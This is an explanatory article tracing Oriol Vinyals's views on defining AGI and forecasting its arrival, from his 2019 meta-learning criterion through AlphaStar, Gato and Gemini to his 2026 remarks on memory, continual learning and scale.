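# Oriol Vinyals on what AGI is and when it will arrive

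## Vinyals's 2019 definition of AGI: solving new problems without retraining

Oriol Vinyals is a Spanish deep learning researcher who joined Google in 2013 and later worked at its laboratory Google DeepMind. He helped develop sequence-to-sequence learning, in which one part of a neural network reads a sequence, such as an English sentence, and another part produces a second sequence, such as its French translation. Google Translate uses the method, according to Google Research's biographical page *Oriol Vinyals*. He and David Silver led AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that beat a top professional at the video game StarCraft II in December 2018. He later co-led Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. He left Google DeepMind in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind shakeup*, and is now a co-founder of Discovery Loop. Dean (2026) writes in *Our Seed Round* that the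 company's goal is AI that can solve important problems in machine learning, science and engineering.

Vinyals has given his views on artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly in interviews, so his wording is often loose and depends on the question he had just been asked. AGI means AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, but people disagree about how broad and how capable it must be. In April 2019, Vinyals tried to avoid that dispute by describing a result that would persuade him that AGI had been achieved.

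### Weights, training and generalisation

A neural network is a mathematical function containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program shows the network an example, measures the error in its output, and changes every weight slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this many times. Once the network is in use, the weights normally stay fixed.

Generalisation means performing well on inputs or tasks unlike those seen in training. Vinyals had helped to show that a network can score well on its training data without generalising. For *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), he, Chiyuan Zhang and three others replaced the true labels in a set of training images with random ones, which left no relationship between images and labels to learn. Standard networks fitted the random labels easily but did no better than chance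 on new images. With the true labels, the same networks did well on new images too. That success cannot be explained by supposing that the networks were in effect simple models with little room to memorise, because, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, a simple model could not have fitted the random labels.

### What he told Fridman

In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Oriol Vinyals*, Fridman asked what it would take to build a system with human-level intelligence. Vinyals answered that AGI is "maybe not very well-defined". He said he would start to believe in it when he saw networks that no longer overfit to a single task (fit it so closely that they are no good for anything else) and had learned "the skill of learning". He thought an approach that could take on new problems without restarting training would be a nice way to define "some form of AGI". He added that the system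 should solve new problems as fast as people do.

His example of what fell short was his own program, AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II. In that game each player commands one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and abilities. AlphaStar's network first learned to imitate recorded human games. It then improved by reinforcement learning, playing against other versions of itself and adjusting its weights according to who won. At the time of the interview it played only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement, describes those limits and says the same training pipeline would work for any race.

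Vinyals distinguished the learning algorithm from the network it produces. The algorithm was general, and he thought it would work for almost any video game and many other problems. But he called the weights, which were trained to play Protoss, "useless even to play another race". To get a Terran player, he would have to discard them and train a new network. He gave no figures in that answer for how badly the Protoss weights play Terran or how much training they might save as a starting point. The second figure would matter because if the old weights reduce the training needed, a Terran player would not have to be trained entirely from scratch.

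DeepMind's next version did not change this. Later in 2019, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it outranked 99.8% of ranked human players and reached the top league with all three races. It used a separate network for each race, and each network took 44 days to train. Each could now face opponents of any race, which added some breadth, but the Terran network could not use anything the Zerg network had learned.

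People do carry over what they have learned. Vinyals's example was that someone who has played all the Atari games (simple arcade-style games, long a standard test for AI) will quickly be "pretty good at the game" when they try a new one. In StarCraft, Vinyals often let the game choose his race at random when he was a teenage competitor, because playing a race taught him what would annoy its players when he faced them. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, one of the professionals AlphaStar beat, specialised in Zerg but still played Protoss at Grandmaster level.

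### Meta-learning

Researchers call the ability he was describing meta-learning, or learning to learn: training a system so that it picks up new tasks quickly. Vinyals had already built a small version. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, started from the observation that a child can learn what a giraffe is from a single picture in a book, while the best deep learning systems needed hundreds or thousands of examples. Their network receives a few labelled pictures together with a new picture to classify. It turns every picture into a list of numbers, compares the new list with each of the labelled ones, and predicts

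$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a(\hat{x}, x_i)\, y_i$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the new picture, the $x_i$ are the $k$ labelled pictures and the $y_i$ are their labels. The number $a(\hat{x}, x_i)$ is larger when $\hat{x}$ and $x_i$ are more alike, and the values of $a$ add up to one. Suppose the labelled set has one picture each of five animals, and $a$ is 0.8 for the giraffe and 0.05 for each of the others. The answer is then "giraffe", even if no giraffe appeared in training.

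The training procedure makes this possible. Each round draws a new handful of classes, gives the network a few examples of each, and tests it on other pictures from the same classes. Because the classes keep changing, memorizing any one of them is of little use, and the network gets better at comparing pictures. Given one drawing of each of 20 handwritten characters that were not in its training data, the network identified further drawings with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing, without any change to its weights. Large language models later did something similar with examples in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

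The same network could handle only a narrow range of new tasks. After training on characters from the world's alphabets, it recognized the ten digits with 72% accuracy when given one example of each. Vinyals and his co-authors warned that if new tasks differ too much from the training tasks, "the model will not work".

### The conditions, and some hard cases

Written out, the 2019 definition has four conditions:

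1. **One network.** The same trained system handles both the old problems and the new one.
2. **A new task.** The problem is not among those it trained on.
3. **No restart.** It builds on its existing weights and does not begin again from blank ones.
4. **Human speed.** It becomes good at the task about as fast as a person would.

A chess engine does not meet this definition, however well it plays. Neither does AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go. It used one learning algorithm for all three games but trained a separate network for each, so it fails the first and third conditions, as AlphaStar does. Superhuman skill does not count under this definition. A system that quickly became decent at everything it tried would come closer to meeting it.

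Translation models show that the word "new" in Vinyals's definition is ambiguous. They translate sentences that nobody has written before, but Vinyals cannot have meant those, since AlphaStar also faced new positions in every game. A new language is a better candidate, and an English-to-French model fails at that. Vinyals told Fridman that image captioning came about when he changed a line of code in a translation system, which was producing captions by the next day. As with AlphaStar, the method transferred, but the network had to train on the new data. A model trained on a hundred languages is harder to classify. Translating between two languages it never saw paired in training could count as a new task or as a recombination of old ones, and the definition has no rule for deciding.

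A person learning a language should meet the definition, since people set the standard, and this example clarifies the last two conditions. Learning Finnish changes the learner's brain, so "no restart" must mean that she keeps what she has already learned, not that the weights stay frozen. Matching Networks happened to meet that stricter requirement. Human speed ranges from minutes for an Atari game to years for a language.

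Speed could also mean either calendar time or amount of experience. According to DeepMind's January announcement, the AlphaStar agents trained for 14 days, and each played up to 200 years' worth of games in that time. They trained for far fewer days than any professional, but with more practice than a human could get in a lifetime. The Atari example only makes sense if speed refers to experience, so the condition is best read as a limit on how much practice the system gets.

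### What he left open

Vinyals said that the domain and the exact benchmark were difficult to pin down, and that the research community might have to work on defining them. Whether a system counts as AGI under his definition depends almost entirely on how different the tasks have to be. If the domain is "recognising handwritten characters from one example", his own 2016 network arguably met all four conditions, though nobody would call it AGI.

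Fridman suggested moving between distant domains, such as from StarCraft to Wikipedia and back, and Vinyals agreed that this would be a good step. He also wanted to stop testing networks on held-out examples of the task they trained on. Meta-learning researchers hold out whole tasks instead. It felt wrong to him that a network trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of photographs, would not work on MNIST, a much simpler set of handwritten digits. He expected progress to follow once somebody published a good benchmark, as it had with ImageNet.

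Later in the conversation he described an agent that classifies images and also generates speech on request, with almost the same network. This is a slightly different goal from solving new problems without retraining, because a network could learn both skills by training on both and still be unable to learn a third. Breadth became the main theme of his later work on generalist agents such as Gato, but according to Z Finance's *对话Gemini负责人* (2026), he still cares most about whether a model can learn new rules and adapt to new environments.

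### Why not the Turing test?

The best-known alternative was the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge holds a written conversation, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell it from a person. Vinyals told Fridman that he loved the idea and found it fairly well-defined, but he would not advise anyone to spend a PhD on it. His reason came from an essay in which Richard Hamming observed that physicists don't work on grand problems like time travel or teleportation because they have no way to attack them. Vinyals saw no plan for passing the full Turing test either, and he thought the statistical approach to language would not be enough without a breakthrough.

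Fridman objected that Vinyals had once been just as doubtful about StarCraft. Vinyals conceded that progress is unpredictable, but said StarCraft was different because he had known the steps would be to imitate human players first and then have agents compete. He said meta-learning was similar in that a researcher could start on a limited domain and measure the results.

This is a good argument about what to work on, but it does less to settle what AGI is. A problem can be hopeless to work on today and still be the right test of AGI, and Vinyals said he didn't know whether the Turing test should come before AGI. He only touched on a better reason for preferring his own test, which is that a conversation samples what a machine can already do and leaves it unclear how much the machine should be able to learn. He asked whether a machine should have to pass in English or in any language. A person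 who gets a question in an unfamiliar language will go away, do some research and try to translate it.

### Generalisation, scale and programs

When Fridman asked about the limits of deep learning, Vinyals named one, generalisation. "All that we're doing is fitting functions to data," he said, and the fit tends to break when new data come from a different source than the training data, and sometimes even when they come from the same source. His clearest evidence was adversarial examples, images altered to make a network give a wrong answer, though the alterations would never fool a person. He did not see much progress on generalisation in this strong sense. His definition of AGI requires generalisation across tasks instead of images.

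Fridman suggested enlarging the training data until it covered anything the test could contain. Vinyals agreed with much of this. He said that scaling up data and models was perhaps the only formula that still worked, and that it kept achieving things people had thought networks could never generalise to. Even so, he said, "I don't think fundamentally it will be solved with this." His concession weakens his case, because a method that keeps exceeding its predicted limits may well do so again. He supported his conclusion with a simple example, sorting numbers.

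One can train a network to sort by showing it many lists along with their sorted versions. Vinyals expected such a network to be fragile, because someone will eventually give it numbers larger or smaller than any it trained on. A short ordinary program can sort a list by taking the numbers one at a time and inserting each into its proper place among those already sorted. The sorted part is in order after every step, so the whole list is in order at the end. This reasoning proves that the program works for every possible input, which no number of examples could prove.

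In his own research, Vinyals had seen networks struggle to sort longer lists. In *Order Matters*, Vinyals, Bengio and Kudlur (2015) trained several networks to sort random numbers between 0 and 1, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole list was in order. The best accuracy was 94% for lists of five numbers, 57% for ten and 10% for fifteen. The experiment didn't test the failure he described to Fridman, since the numbers always came from the same range.

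As a remedy, Vinyals proposed combining deep learning with programs, and in particular with program synthesis, where a system writes the code itself. Asked to sort numbers, the system would write a program to sort them. This is attractive for problems with an exact specification, because a program can be proved correct against it. Recognising a giraffe has no such specification, and even for sorting, somebody has to check that the system wrote the right program. The proposal also loosens the first of his four conditions. He told Fridman that the thing that learns new tasks "might not be a neural network" alone; it could be a network with an optimisation algorithm attached.

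## Generalist agents as the target

By July 2022, when Vinyals returned to the Lex Fridman Podcast, he thought researchers had made real progress on the ability he had asked for in 2019, learning a new task without restarting training. He dated most of that progress from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Older language systems usually did one job, such as translating between two languages or judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. GPT-3 could attempt either job if the prompt contained a few examples. For example, if a prompt lists three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word alone, the most likely continuation is the fourth word's translation. The model produces it without any change to its weights.

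Vinyals saw this as a continuation of his 2016 work, and saw the handful of labelled pictures in that work as an early kind of prompt. GPT-3's prompts were in ordinary language, which can describe almost any task. Researchers then added vision. Flamingo, a DeepMind model from 2022, could do arithmetic on photographs of numbers after seeing a few worked examples. Actions were a natural next addition, because "up", "down", "left" and "right" can go into a sequence as words do.

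This changed what he wanted to measure. He said DeepMind's programs had reached "101% performance" in Go, chess and StarCraft, and that the next generation might reach 20% across all tasks. He also hoped that in five years or so a person could teach one system to play StarCraft by talking to it, showing it examples and giving it the Wikipedia page, though perhaps not to AlphaStar's level. Gato, which DeepMind had published two months before the interview, did much better on breadth than on this kind of learning.

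### How Gato works

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) described a single network that uses the same weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Vinyals, a co-author, advised on the architecture, training and benchmarks. He calls a model an agent if it can act in an environment, receive a new observation and act again.

Gato's designers first turned every kind of data into a sequence of small pieces, called tokens:

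- **Text** becomes whole numbers from 0 to 31,999, each standing for a common word or part of a word.
- **Images** become blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, read row by row like a page.
- **Button presses** become whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- **Continuous quantities**, such as the force on a robot's joint, go onto a scale from −1 to 1, which is cut into 1,024 equal bins and numbered from 32,000. A value of 0.5 falls in bin 768, so its token is 32,768.

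The network then converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that it can adjust during training. Vinyals simplified this when he told Fridman that images had their own range of whole numbers. The published system converts the pixel blocks directly into vectors.

A game now looks like a text: observation, action, observation, action. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reads the sequence and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training reduces the loss

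$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l \,\log p_\theta(s_l \mid s_1,\dots,s_{l-1})$$

where $s_l$ is the token at position $l$, $p_\theta$ is the probability that the network with weights $\theta$ gives it, and $m_l$ is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. If the recorded player moved left and the network gave "left" a probability of 0.5, that step adds 0.69 to the loss. At 0.9 it adds only 0.11. Because of the zeros, Gato never learns to predict what it will see next, only what to write or do.

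Gato learned by imitation rather than from rewards. For the simulated tasks, Reed and colleagues recorded specialist agents trained by reinforcement learning, and found it worked best to keep only the episodes that scored at least 80% of what the expert could achieve. To run Gato, they gave it a recorded demonstration of the task followed by the first observation. Gato produced an action one token at a time, the game or robot carried out the action, and the next observation was added to the sequence.

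The network had about 1.2 billion weights. That was small even then (Vinyals said 100 billion was common), but a larger one would have been too slow to control the robot in real time.

### Broad skills, uneven transfer

Gato trained on 604 tasks, but its range was a little narrower than that number suggests, since 254 of them took place in one simulated 3D environment, DM Lab. Reed and colleagues scored the control tasks on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the specialist expert, and Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of them. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. Its conversation was rudimentary, and its replies were often superficial or wrong.

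To test whether this training helped with new tasks, the team removed four tasks from the training data. They then fine-tuned a smaller version of Gato on each one, training its existing weights further on a limited number of demonstrations, and compared it with networks that had seen less data or none. Pretraining on all the remaining data gave the best results on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and assembling parts with a simulated robot arm. On a DM Lab foraging task, pretraining on DM Lab data alone was enough. On Atari boxing, a network starting from random weights did better than all the pretrained ones, possibly because the game looks so unlike the rest of the data.

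Results on the real robot were more encouraging. Gato's training data had only shown the robot stacking red blocks on blue ones. After 500 human demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes to collect, the full-size Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. Gato's existing weights clearly saved a lot of training, which is more than Vinyals had claimed for AlphaStar's, though a person who could already stack red on blue would need only one sentence of instruction.

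Gato did not show the kind of in-context learning that had excited Vinyals about GPT-3. Its context window, the amount of input it could consider at once, was 1,024 tokens, and a single image could use more than a hundred of them. In early tests on new environments, adding a demonstration to the prompt made no significant difference. Vinyals told Fridman that Gato showed a system could be prompted to play simple Atari games. That was true of games Gato had trained on, where the demonstration identified which known task to perform.

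### "Not the end, it's the beginning"

Fridman asked Vinyals what he meant by tweeting that Gato was not the end but the beginning. Vinyals answered that Gato was small, performed worse than the teachers it had learned from, and could not produce images. He had hoped that training one network on both internet text and Atari games would improve its performance on each, but said "we didn't quite see" that. He expected scale to help. He also wanted to describe tasks and actions in words, so that a model could apply what it had learned about language to games.

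Reviewers made similar complaints. The survey *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) noted that Gato did worse than specialist reinforcement-learning agents. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that Gato did not fully benefit from its shared framework. The second finding is more damaging to the idea of one model for everything, because putting tasks in one network is mostly a convenience if they don't help each other.

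Reed and colleagues responded by proposing a larger model. A network of the same size that they had trained only on Atari beat the average human on 44 games, compared with 23 for the full Gato, so Gato may have lacked the capacity to learn all its tasks well. They also tested three model sizes, and the larger ones did better after the same amount of training data. But this comparison used tasks from the training set, so it is good evidence that a larger Gato would have performed better and weaker evidence that its skills would have started to combine.

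Later work supports the general approach. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes an agent for robot manipulation, navigation, games and user interfaces that beats or nearly matches specialist systems. Its developers started from a model that could already process text and images, whereas Gato started from random weights. Vinyals had discussed this choice with Fridman. To build Flamingo, researchers froze the 70 billion weights of a language model called Chinchilla and added about 10 billion more to handle images, so nothing Chinchilla had learned was lost. Vinyals found it "very sad" that the field usually threw old weights away, and thought this kind of reuse would last.

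By May 2026, Vinyals said he had seen useful transfer from one kind of data to another, according to Z Finance's translation of an interview. He probably hadn't yet seen what he called the GPT moment for images and video, when a model would learn as much about the world from pictures alone as language models have learned from text.

### A digital body

Gemini, which began in early 2023, applied the one-model idea to Google's products. Google was already using many separate machine learning models, and Vinyals recalls thinking that one model better than their average would be a huge step forward (*Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, an edited conversation in The Transcript Desk, May 2026). That is easier than beating the best specialist at every task, and it matches his earlier talk of 20% across everything.

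In December 2024, as Google introduced Gemini 2.0, Vinyals described such a model as a kind of "CPU". A computer's processor does little without a keyboard, a disk and a network. The next step, he said on Google DeepMind's podcast, was to give the model a "digital body" so that it could act by itself. His main example, according to The Decoder's *DeepMind Vice President sees AI on the brink of a fundamental shift*, was the web browser, where a model could in principle do anything a person can. Wallstreetcn's *Google Gemini head explains* (2024) adds that he considered the digital body key to advancing AGI and linked it to more complex tasks and more personal services. Gato used separate encodings for joint forces and button presses, whereas a model in a browser can do many different tasks by clicking and typing.

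Such agents depend on scaffolding, the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, divides a job into steps and passes results between copies of it. For an office move, for example, a developer may decide in advance that one sub-agent collects quotes and another reads the lease. In the May 2026 interview, Unsupervised Learning's *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning*, Vinyals argued that models would eventually write their own scaffolding. According to Z Finance's summary, they may also create tools and sub-agents to suit each task. The idea resembles the program synthesis he proposed in 2019, and someone would still have to check the result.

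Vinyals's Google colleague Logan Kilpatrick was more specific about timing. In Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, he estimates that the scaffolding that startups are now building will be useful for about 12 months before models absorb it. Both men worked for a company that sells models, and Google was meanwhile using its own scaffolding, Antigravity, across Search, the Gemini app and its developer tools. Google's products have at least moved in the direction Vinyals described. *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* (Montti, 2026) reports that Gemini is shifting from answering questions to getting things done for its users.

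### Fixed weights and working memory

A digital body lets a model act, but doesn't let it learn from the results. Vinyals told Fridman in 2022 that language models were "passive observers" of data that people had produced. Once in use they acted, but their weights no longer changed, and the same had been true of AlphaGo and AlphaStar when they played humans. He compared the weights to a computer's hard drive and the context window to its working memory. A model could remember your name only while it was within the roughly 2,000 words that the context window held.

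If the owner of a small firm tells the assistant that handles its expenses in March to file taxi receipts under client travel, the assistant has to get this right in June without a reminder.

The simplest remedy is a context window long enough to still include March's conversation. Context windows have grown greatly, and in 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 could take in a million tokens. But long windows require a lot of computation, because in a standard transformer every token attends to the others, so a sequence twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. A working life's worth of experience would also eventually fill a window of any length.

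The assistant could instead write a note, "taxis: client travel", and look it up in June. Its weights stay the same and its context holds only the notes it needs. A common way to find the right notes is to turn every note into a vector and pick those closest to the current request's vector, much as Vinyals's 2016 network compared pictures. Relying on notes can go wrong if the assistant never writes the note or fails to find it.

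The last option is to update the weights, so that the rule becomes part of the network. This is closest to what happens in a person. The best-known danger is catastrophic forgetting, where training on new material damages what the network learned before.

In 2022 Vinyals thought a model might learn new tasks from the prompt alone or with a bit of further training, and said researchers would have to try both. By May 2026 he favoured notes over memory stored in the weights. According to Unsupervised Learning's summary, he argued that memory organised like a file system is more practical when a company serves a model at scale. Z Finance also reports that he prefers a personal knowledge base to training different weights for each user.

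The storage requirements support his argument. A model of Chinchilla's size, stored at two bytes per weight, takes up 140 gigabytes, so separate copies for a million users would need 140 million gigabytes. A provider can also serve many users at once with one shared copy, which is much harder if each user's weights differ. Notes also have the advantage that users can read, correct or delete them. An engineer could reduce the storage needed by freezing the main model and training only a small set of extra weights for each person, on the same principle as Flamingo. That would weaken the argument from cost, though each user's extra weights would still need training and testing.

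Notes work less well for improving a skill. For a fact like "Taxis: client travel", a written note is all the assistant needs. But someone who has played a thousand games of StarCraft knows a great deal that wouldn't fit in a file of advice, however well organised. Notes can convey that kind of experience only if the model is very good at turning written advice into competent play, so the approach relies heavily on in-context learning. According to Z Finance's summary, Vinyals named continual learning from real experience as the most important thing today's models lack. His preference for notes makes sense for a product with very many users, but it is less obvious that notes would give models this ability.

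### Learning from experience in 2026

Other researchers think memory belongs in the weights. Morris (2025) argues this in *Stuffing Context is not Memory, Updating Weights is*. According to AI Engineer (2025), he accepted that retrieval has a practical head start, because the databases for it already exist and ChatGPT's memory works this way, but he predicted that it would not remain the only method. Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin founded Engram, a company based on the opposite bet to Vinyals's. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, they propose training a team's knowledge directly into a model, so that it knows the company the way an employee of several years does. They imagine everyone having a model that trains continuously.

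Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further. He and Khurram Javed co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that needs constant updating. If they are right, no amount of training before release will be enough. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with ideas behind an algorithm they call continual backprop.

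Google researcher Ali Behrouz has also worked on this. He has designed networks in which some layers update often and others rarely, so that a model can adapt to new material while its core knowledge stays stable. He has also studied a form of "sleep" in which a model consolidates its memories. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nested Learning* (2026) mentions that Jeff Dean, who led Gemini with Vinyals and Noam Shazeer, praised the approach as a possible paradigm shift.

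These ideas are promising, though several come from founders with a company to promote. None has yet replaced the usual practice of training a model, fixing its weights and releasing it. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder, said in *How to Build the Future*, a 2026 interview, that continual learning and some aspects of memory were "still unsolved".

### How far scale can go

Vinyals told Fridman in 2022 that scaling up was necessary for building very complex systems but possibly not sufficient, and that the field might need a couple of breakthroughs. He also saw a problem with how researchers save money by testing small models and extrapolating. On some harder benchmarks, a model performs at chance until it reaches a certain size, so small experiments can't show which design will do well.

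In December 2024 Vinyals put more weight on diminishing returns. He compared scaling to tidying a room, where the first ten minutes make a massive difference and ten more minutes after seven hours make none. But scaling can have diminishing returns and still work. If every tenfold increase in computing cut a model's errors by a tenth, the model would keep improving, though each step would take ten times as much computing as the one before. So it is too strong to say that further effort eventually makes no difference, unless the data run out. He was also worried about running out of data, and said DeepMind was experimenting with synthetic data and with video, from which a model might learn some physics without words.

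By May 2026 he sounded more impressed by scale again, at least for video. Objects in generated scenes used to vanish when they turned around, and he told his Gemini colleagues that training at scale on a wider mix of data had been enough to make scenes consistent. But in the same conversation, he was pleasantly surprised by small models. Each new generation of Flash, Gemini's smaller and cheaper version, had been matching or beating the previous generation's larger Pro. Part of the method is distillation, which he had worked on with Dean and Geoffrey Hinton years earlier. It requires training a large network first, then training a small one on its outputs.

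Vinyals argued on Unsupervised Learning that a shortage of data limits reinforcement learning for language models in a way it never did for game-playing programs. AlphaStar could play itself as often as DeepMind's computers allowed, and every game ended with a clear winner. Few of the tasks people give an assistant can be repeated millions of times and scored reliably. Mathematics and programming come closest, and he said training on these narrow subjects carries over to others surprisingly well.

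## How near Vinyals has thought AGI to be, 2019 to 2026

Interviewers have asked Vinyals whether AI will reach human level, whether it will go far beyond that, and whether AGI already exists. By 2022 he was sure that AI would reach human level in his lifetime, but not that it would go far beyond people in general. In May 2026 he said that "in some way, AGI is here". He gave no year for AGI in any of these statements. He has used phrases such as "relatively soon" and "pretty close", whose meaning depends a lot on what he was describing at the time.

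### 2019: a first step "relatively soon"

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in April 2019, Vinyals said the field was "quite far" from a machine that could pass the full Turing test. He was more hopeful about meta-learning, and thought a first step towards a network that solves new problems without restarting its training could come "relatively soon". Fridman suggested a harder version, moving from StarCraft to Wikipedia and back, which Vinyals said felt "quite hard and far".

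He didn't say when AGI as a whole would arrive, because he thought people meant different things by it. His "relatively soon" referred only to early progress on the ability he had used to define AGI. That forecast proved right the following year, when GPT-3 came out and could pick up simple tasks from examples in a prompt.

### 2022: human level "in my lifetime"

On the Lex Fridman Podcast of 26 July 2022, Fridman asked whether people would build an AGI in Vinyals's lifetime that undeniably reached human level and went far beyond it. Vinyals was "definitely convinced" about human level. He thought going far beyond it was possible, but "not so clear in my lifetime".

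Fridman had set the time frame as Vinyals's lifetime, which could easily run into the 2060s, since Vinyals was a teenager in 1998. His answer shows that he was confident AI would reach human level, but gives very little indication of when he expected it to.

He separated the two goals because of how language models learn. They begin by imitating people, and he thought imitation could take them to human level. To go further, they would need reinforcement learning, and therefore a reward function, a rule that scores how well the model has done.

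The mathematics of imitation supports this. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that people give answer $x$ to some question, and $q(x)$ the probability that the model gives it. The model's average loss in training is

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $H(p)$ measures how much people's answers vary, which training can't change. $D(p\,\|\,q)$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from people's, and it is zero only when they are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when the model answers exactly as people do, including their mistakes. If 70% of the doctors in the data misdiagnose a rare disease, a perfect imitator will misdiagnose it 70% of the time.

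A reward function doesn't have this limit. In Go, Vinyals's favourite example of AI exceeding people, the reward is for winning, so a program earns more of it by finding better moves than any person would play. But he wasn't sure anyone could define a reward that would take a general system from human level to well beyond it.

Earlier in the same Lex Fridman Podcast interview, for example, Fridman suggested training an AI interviewer to make conversations exciting. Vinyals liked the idea but knew of no way to compute excitement, so people would have to supply the ratings. He had a similar doubt about search, where a program generates many possible answers and discards the bad ones. Search had helped AlphaCode, a DeepMind system, reach human level in programming contests, but in many other tasks it isn't clear which answers to discard.

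Human ratings can still take a model somewhat past human performance, because it is often easier to recognise a good interview question than to think of one. The ratings stop helping when raters can't tell good work from bad, as might happen with a very long mathematical proof.

Imitation can also take a model further than Vinyals's answer suggests. Suppose 70% of doctors diagnose a certain disease correctly. A model that imitates them and always gives their most common answer will get it right every time, so it will do better than the average doctor without any reward function. It will still fail on a rare disease that most doctors get wrong. A model can also combine knowledge from more fields than any one person could study. The boundary between human level and beyond is therefore blurry, and Vinyals did say that "beyond" was tricky to define.

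### Going beyond people, 2024 to 2026

By December 2024, reinforcement learning was a standard part of how Google trained its models. On DeepMind's podcast, Vinyals described training in two steps, imitation and then reinforcement learning, according to the summary in Let's Play Index's *Gemini 2.0 and the evolution of agentic AI with Oriol Vinyals*.

He also said in that interview that narrow superintelligence already existed. His example, which The Decoder quotes, was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He expected superintelligence from more general models to appear first in scientific fields like protein research, perhaps after some specialisation. This fits his reasoning in 2022, since researchers can compare a predicted protein structure with one measured in a laboratory. His remarks don't imply that he thought superintelligence across all fields was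 close.

In May 2026 Vinyals discussed what would count as a "Move 37" moment for science or machine learning research, according to Unsupervised Learning. AlphaGo played Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professional commentators first thought it was a mistake, but it turned out to be excellent. Vinyals also said he was actively working on models that reprogram and improve themselves, according to Z Finance's translation. If that works, it could take models past human level, at least in machine learning research, where researchers can measure whether a new model is better than the old one.

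### His forecasting record

Vinyals has often been too pessimistic about his own field. When he began working on StarCraft II at DeepMind, he didn't think a neural network could play the full game. Before AlphaStar's first match against a professional, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, he emailed his team predicting a 5–0 loss, but AlphaStar won 5–0. He had some reason to expect a loss, because the team had tested AlphaStar against a weaker player and knew TLO was much stronger than that player, even playing Protoss instead of his usual Zerg.

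The team then invited Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a Protoss specialist. His rating was about a thousand points higher than TLO's with that race, which Vinyals took to mean that MaNa had a 99% chance of beating TLO. Vinyals, who told Fridman he was "kind of a pessimist in general", thought MaNa would be impossible to beat and would have been happy for AlphaStar to win one game. AlphaStar had since improved, and it won 5–0 again.

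He was also too pessimistic about language. In 2019 he thought the statistical approach wouldn't pass the Turing test without a breakthrough. In 2022, while discussing with Fridman what an AI interviewer would need, Vinyals said that three years earlier he would have called it "very far", which matches what he said in 2019. He had changed his mind because imitation at internet scale had put basic knowledge about the world into the models' weights, though he thought the models still lacked experience of their own.

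At the start of the 2022 interview, he said that within his lifetime two AI systems might hold an interview good enough to teach a listener the basics of a topic. In September 2024, Google's NotebookLM began turning documents into podcast-style conversations between two AI voices.

He has also been too optimistic. He had hoped that training Gato on both text and games would make it better at each, but it mostly didn't. His most precise forecast, made in July 2022, was that in about five years people would be able to teach a system to play StarCraft by talking to it. That forecast is still open, since the five years end around July 2027.

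The StarCraft predictions are a reason, though a weak one, to suspect that his doubts about AI going far beyond people are too pessimistic as well. They all concerned one game and looked at most a few years ahead, so they don't show how accurate he is over decades. People are also more likely to retell the stories in which things went surprisingly well.

### The argument that AGI is already here

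In December 2024, Vinyals said that if a secret lab had given him that year's models five or ten years earlier, he would have concluded that they came from a future where AGI had either happened or was very close. He thought people had become less impressed because they noticed more faults as they got closer to AGI, such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Taking a broader view, he felt "it's getting pretty close".

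He made a stronger version of the argument on the Unsupervised Learning episode of 22 May 2026, which he recorded the day after Google's annual developer conference. It has three steps:

1. If someone had shown him today's models about seven years ago, he would probably have called them AGI.
2. Expectations of AGI have risen since then.
3. AGI is therefore here by the older standard, though not yet in the form he wants to see.

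The main thing he found missing was continual learning.

Models improved greatly between the two interviews, so it makes sense that Vinyals went from calling AGI "pretty close" to saying it is "in some way" here. He is also right that people's expectations have risen. A model that could converse fluently about almost any subject would have astonished most researchers in 2019, and is now an ordinary product.

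But people sometimes raise a standard because they have learned something. Many once thought that playing chess at the highest level would require general intelligence. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the sensible conclusion was that chess didn't require it, and hardly anyone thought Deep Blue was generally intelligent. If today's models can do things that seemed to require AGI in 2019, some of those things may not require it either. Anyone making the argument needs a reason to think the older standard was better.

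#### First impressions

The secret-lab example is about someone's reaction on first playing with a model. That person could miss faults that only appear after months of use, such as an invented legal citation among twenty real ones, or a mistake the model repeats a week after its user corrected it. Someone in 2019 might have called the model AGI and then changed their mind without changing their standard for AGI.

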